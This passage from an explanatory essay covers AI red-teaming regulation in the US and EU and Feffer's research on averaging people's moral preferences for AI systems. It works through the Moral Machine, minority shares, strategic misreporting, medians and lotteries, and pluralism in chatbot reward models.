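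Besides defining red-teaming, Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results and describe what they had done in response. These reports covered two of the paper's questions about what happens after red-teaming, although only officials were guaranteed to see them. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order had also given NIST until July 26, 2024, to produce red-teaming guidelines, as Carnegie Mellon University noted on its page for the meeting. That day NIST published its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide to managing risk. The profile describes teams made up of ordinary users, experts, both, or people working with AI. It says that a team's background and expertise affect the quality of its results. This helps answer who should take part, but the profile does not set a minimum for time, money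 or the contents of a public report.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce that risk. The Act also requires technical documentation that describes the testing, the evaluation criteria and the results. Developers must give this documentation to regulators on request, but they need not publish it in full.

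The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, covers more of the question bank. Signatories decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, assign responsibility for managing it and report to the EU's AI Office. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Developers still propose their own thresholds, so the code still sets no pass mark. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers, which gives an outside body some power over how developers answer the questions.

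The United States has taken a less formal route. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That partly answers the questions about access and time, and brings in testers from outside the developer. But early access leaves largely open which risks officials will look for, how they will judge a model and who will fix what they find. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

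## Feffer's work on whose preferences an AI system should follow

A team that tests a chatbot for hate speech has to decide what counts as hate speech. The 2024 red-teaming paper called hate speech a dissentive risk because people disagree about what it is. Whoever writes the testers' instructions therefore decides for everyone else. To avoid this, a developer could ask thousands of people and combine their answers. Feffer studied that idea in two papers from 2023, and he and his co-authors doubted that it would work as simply as its supporters hoped.

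In *AI Alignment through Participation and Evaluation*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Maryland, Feffer (2026) later argued that letting people take part in designing an AI system and having them evaluate it both fall short of the stated goal of making the system reflect the values of the people it affects.

### Averaging people's moral preferences

Participatory machine learning methods give affected people a say in how a machine-learning system is designed. Many rely on preference elicitation, which means asking people to choose between options to infer what they value. The largest example is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes for a self-driving car about to crash and asked them to pick one. For instance, the car might hit a barrier and kill several young passengers, or run over two elderly pedestrians in a crosswalk.

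Its creators wanted to learn how people think about such cases. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using the same data to make the decisions. The data contained 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. From each person's choices they estimated a preference vector, which is a list of weights for how much each feature of an outcome counts for or against it. They then averaged the vectors, and a car could use the average to score its options.

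For example, one voter might count each death as −1 and subtract another 1.5 if the victims are pedestrians. She scores the death of two passengers at −2 and the death of one pedestrian at −2.5, so she would sacrifice the passengers. A second voter also counts each death as −1 but adds 0.5 if the victims are pedestrians. He scores the same outcomes at −2 and −0.5, so he would sacrifice the pedestrian. Their average weights are −1 and −0.5, which give scores of −2 and −1.5, so the car would hit the pedestrian. Doubling all the weights would double the scores without changing the choice, so only the direction of the weight vector matters.

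Noothigattu and colleagues planned to finish with a vote in which the combined model stands in for the whole population. They proved that, under the statistical models they used, the option with the highest score would win with any of the common voting rules. This makes the method fast, and it also means that the averaging determines whose values count before the vote takes place.

They proposed the method only as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no law covers the situation. They also said they chose simple statistical methods to illustrate a framework that could use others, so a fault in the averaging does not affect every version of their idea.

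### What a minority gets from an honest vote

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) asked how averaging preferences affects people who are outnumbered. Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same preference vector. The minority makes up a share *a* < 1/2 of the population. People report their vectors directly, and every vector has a length of one, so nobody can gain influence by reporting bigger numbers. The dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions.

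Under these assumptions, the angle between two arrows measures how often they disagree. Groups that point the same way never disagree, groups 90 degrees apart disagree about half of all dilemmas, and groups 180 degrees apart disagree about all of them. The average lies somewhere between the two groups, so it agrees with them whenever they agree with each other. When they disagree, the minority wins the cases in which the average departs from the majority's view. Its share of the disputes is therefore:

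minority's share = (angle between average and majority) ÷ (angle between the two groups)

Suppose the minority is 30 percent of the population, and the majority's arrow points east while the minority's points north. The average has an eastward component of 0.7 and a northward component of 0.3, so it points 23.2 degrees north of east. That is about 26 percent of the 90 degrees between the two arrows, a little less than the minority's share of the population.

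If the minority's arrow is 150 degrees from the majority's, it points mostly west, so much of its pull cancels the majority's instead of turning the average. The average is then 0.44 to the east and 0.15 to the north, only 18.8 degrees from the majority's direction, and the minority wins about 12.5 percent of the disputes. It would win almost exactly 30 percent at 10 degrees and none at 180 degrees.

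The minority's share thus shrinks as the disagreement grows. When the angle increases from 90 to 150 degrees, the proportion of all dilemmas that the system decides against the minority rises from 37 to 73 percent, while the proportion it decides against the majority falls from 13 to 10 percent.

A defender of averaging could question why Feffer and colleagues measure fairness against proportional shares. If people voted on each dilemma separately and the majority won, a uniform minority of 30 percent would lose every dispute. The minority does better under averaging if everyone reports their preferences honestly. The weakness of averaging is that it looks like a compromise between everyone's views, but the size of that compromise depends on geometry that few voters would ever hear about.

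### When people misreport their views

The results so far apply when everyone reports their preferences honestly. But a group that knows how the averaging works can misreport its preferences to try to move the average toward its own views, and the majority can move it all the way.

In the earlier example, where the groups are 90 degrees apart, the majority can win every dispute by misreporting its view. The minority reports its true view, due north. The majority believes in due east but reports an arrow 25.4 degrees south of east. The southward part of the majority's pull is then 0.3, which cancels the minority's northward pull of 0.3, so the average points due east.

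The minority cannot counter this. With 30 percent of the population, it can move the average at most 25.4 degrees (the arcsine of *a*/(1 − *a*), here 0.3/0.7) from whatever the majority reports, and it is already doing so. Neither group can gain by changing its report, so this is a pure strategy equilibrium ("pure" because neither group chooses at random).

The same reasoning applies to other angles, because the majority can offset any report the minority makes. If the average pointed anywhere other than the majority's true view, the majority would change its report, so the minority gains nothing in any pure strategy equilibrium.

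Such an equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than 180 degrees minus that same arcsine apart, which is about 155 degrees for a 30 percent minority. If they are 160 degrees apart, the majority again tilts its report 25.4 degrees away from the minority, which takes it past the point directly opposite the minority's view. The shorter way around the circle now runs in the other direction, so the minority reverses its report and pulls the average that way. The majority then reverses its tilt, the minority reverses again, and they never settle. The limit falls as the groups get closer in size, and is about 125 degrees for a 45 percent minority.

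Instability does not necessarily help the minority. The groups could still settle into choosing their reports at random, and the theorems do not give the minority's share in that case.

### Medians and lotteries

Feffer and colleagues considered other ways to combine the vectors. One is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight separately. It removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the minority loses every dispute, even when everyone is honest. This is because more than half of the population reports the same vector, so the middle value is always the majority's. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, would also be the majority's vector.

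The other option is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. Economists call this randomized dictatorship. Nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences, because what they report matters only if they are picked, and then it alone determines the outcome.

| Method, with a 30 percent minority | Disputes the minority wins at 90 degrees | At 150 degrees | Can a group gain by misreporting? |
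|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, honest reports | 26% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Averaging, in equilibrium | 0% | 0% | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 0% | No |
| One person chosen at random | 30% on average | 30% on average | No |

The result in the last row holds only on average. If the designers randomly choose one person for the whole system, the minority has a 30 percent chance of winning every dispute and a 70 percent chance of winning none. If they draw again for each dilemma, the minority will win about 30 percent of disputes over time, but two identical crashes could end with different people dead because of the draw. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who analyzed such schemes in the 1970s, thought they left too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues also cite a worry that people may not want to be bound by a stranger's preferences.

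Feffer and colleagues had no replacement to recommend. They quoted the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who proved in 1973 that no voting system based on self-interested ballots can guarantee an efficient result without making someone a dictator. Zeckhauser wondered whether people had been approaching the problem in the wrong frame of mind, and they took that as a reason to look beyond voting schemes.

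### How far the theorems reach

The results for honest voters depend heavily on the dilemmas being evenly spread. At 90 degrees, the disputes cover a 90-degree range, and the minority wins those in a 23-degree slice of it. The minority would usually win if most real crashes fell in that slice, and would win almost nothing if almost none did. The majority's strategy works for any mix of crashes, because the majority wins every dispute once the average matches its true view.

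Real groups may also be closer together than the most striking examples. The paper illustrates its vectors with one person who would rather sacrifice pedestrians and another who would rather sacrifice passengers, but both want fewer people to die. If two groups' vectors are 60 degrees apart and everyone reports their preferences honestly, averaging lets a 30 percent minority get its way in about 28 percent of disputes, which few people would call tyranny.

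No real group is uniform. Feffer and colleagues wrote that the problems "do not simply disappear" when people within a group differ, but their theorems do not cover that case, and the differences could help either side. Disagreement within a group shortens its average arrow. If this halved the length of the majority's arrow, the minority in the 90-degree example would win about 45 percent of its disputes with the majority's typical view. If the minority were divided instead, it would win fewer than 26 percent.

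Feffer and colleagues also departed from the original proposal by fixing the length of the vectors, to keep any one person from having undue influence. Noothigattu and colleagues assumed the same amount of random noise in everyone's judgments, so their method would tend to give a longer vector to someone who answers consistently than to someone who wavers. A small group with firm views could then have influence out of proportion to its size. Fixing the length prevents this and is a sensible rule for voting, but it makes Feffer and colleagues' model less like the system they were criticizing.

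To cheat as the majority does in the model, people need to know the size of each group and the direction of the average, and they need to be able to report a vector. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered about 14 either-or questions each, and they had little reason to lie because their answers would not control any car. The strategic results are a warning about what could happen if such a survey controlled something people cared about.

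Feffer and colleagues argue, in a proof sketch, that members of a group would not have to coordinate. Because everyone in the group wants the same thing, anyone whose report was not the best for the group would gain by changing it. The argument is convincing as an explanation of the majority's victory, since each member can move the average closer to the majority's view until the average reaches it.

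It is much less convincing for the instability. At 160 degrees, the minority gains by reversing its report only if enough members do so together to swing the average well to the other side. Among a million voters, one who reversed alone would move the average very slightly in the wrong direction, so nobody would want to go first. Without coordination, the majority could keep winning at 160 degrees too.

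### From choosing options to taking part

In a single-author summary also titled *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer (2023) discussed what the theorems leave out. Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not determine which options they should have been given. In a real emergency, the car might sound its horn or use an emergency brake, but the Moral Machine offered only two outcomes, both of which involved deaths. He also asked whose values the sample represented, and how much power respondents had compared with the engineers who wrote the questions.

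In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) had raised a similar objection about schools. Many cities let families rank schools and use an algorithm to assign places. Robertson and Salehi argued that satisfying individual preferences this way can hold back social justice when good places are scarce. Parents can rank schools, but they can't use the form to ask the city to improve their local school.

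Feffer's other 2023 paper, *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, written with Skirpan and colleagues, is broader. It reviews the literature, compares several existing methods and critically examines the leap from structured preference elicitation to participatory design. It also proposes ten axes for evaluating the participation of people without technical training. A project could therefore do well on one axis and badly on another, and simply calling it "participatory" would hide that difference. The question bank for red-teaming, published a year later, takes much the same approach.

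Two projects show how much the word can cover. Freedman and colleagues, in research that both Noothigattu's and Feffer's teams cite, asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare eight simplified types of kidney patient. The answers were used only to break ties between plans that would give the same number of patients a kidney, so the workers influenced a single setting in a system that someone else had designed. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, helped volunteers at a nonprofit build algorithms from their own comparisons.

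That kind of limited role seems common. Delgado and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 papers and interviewed 12 people who work on AI. They found that most projects consulted participants about particular parameters but did not let them make key design decisions. Their survey, which was separate from Feffer's, supports his later complaint that AI researchers and practitioners understand participation poorly.

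In both his paper with Heidari and Lipton and his own summary of it, Feffer suggests that voting cannot replace discussion. People who talk may change their minds or find an option that was not on the list. But discussion has to end, and a group that still disagrees will need a rule for deciding, so the problems with averages, medians and lotteries come back. Participants also have unequal power. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, who reviewed research on participatory AI and justice, warned that participatory design can reinforce power imbalances even when the designers mean well.

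### Conflicting preferences in language models

Self-driving cars rarely have to choose between two sets of victims, but chatbots often answer disputed questions. Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better. They use these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, argue that a single reward model reduces varied judgments to one "majoritarian compromise." Further training then concentrates the chatbot's behavior around that compromise, which can push minority views aside.

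This is close to what Feffer, Heidari and Lipton worried about, though their formula does not directly apply to reward models. They studied a method that estimates a vector for each person and then averages them. A reward model is usually trained on everyone's choices at once, without a separate estimate of what each person values. The 26 percent and 12.5 percent in the worked example are not estimates of how often a chatbot follows a minority's preferences.

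In the Harvard doctoral thesis *New Paradigms in Social Choice*, Halpern (2025) explains why older voting theory is hard to apply here. Aligning a language model resembles the classic problem of combining preferences, except that each person may have judged only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. In the 2023 model, by contrast, everyone can report a complete set of weights. A minority could lose out even before preferences are averaged if its members never saw the answers they would have objected to.

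In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) took what he called a "red teaming" approach to AI systems that are supposed to follow society's combined values, asking how someone could manipulate those values to bias the AI. He described the problem as overlooked, which was a little too strong, because Feffer and colleagues had worked out one version of it in 2023, in which the majority misreports its views. Baum's approach also suggests a practical use for the 2023 theorems. Before anyone relied on a preference survey, a red team could test it by giving some participants the group sizes and the current average and seeing how far they could move the result.

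Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, proposed trying out participatory machine learning in online communities, because their members are already used to stating and arguing about their values. This would supply some of the discussion missing from the Moral Machine, at a scale large enough to be useful for technical work. It would also introduce a new bias, since people choose which online communities to join and tend to leave those they find unpleasant.
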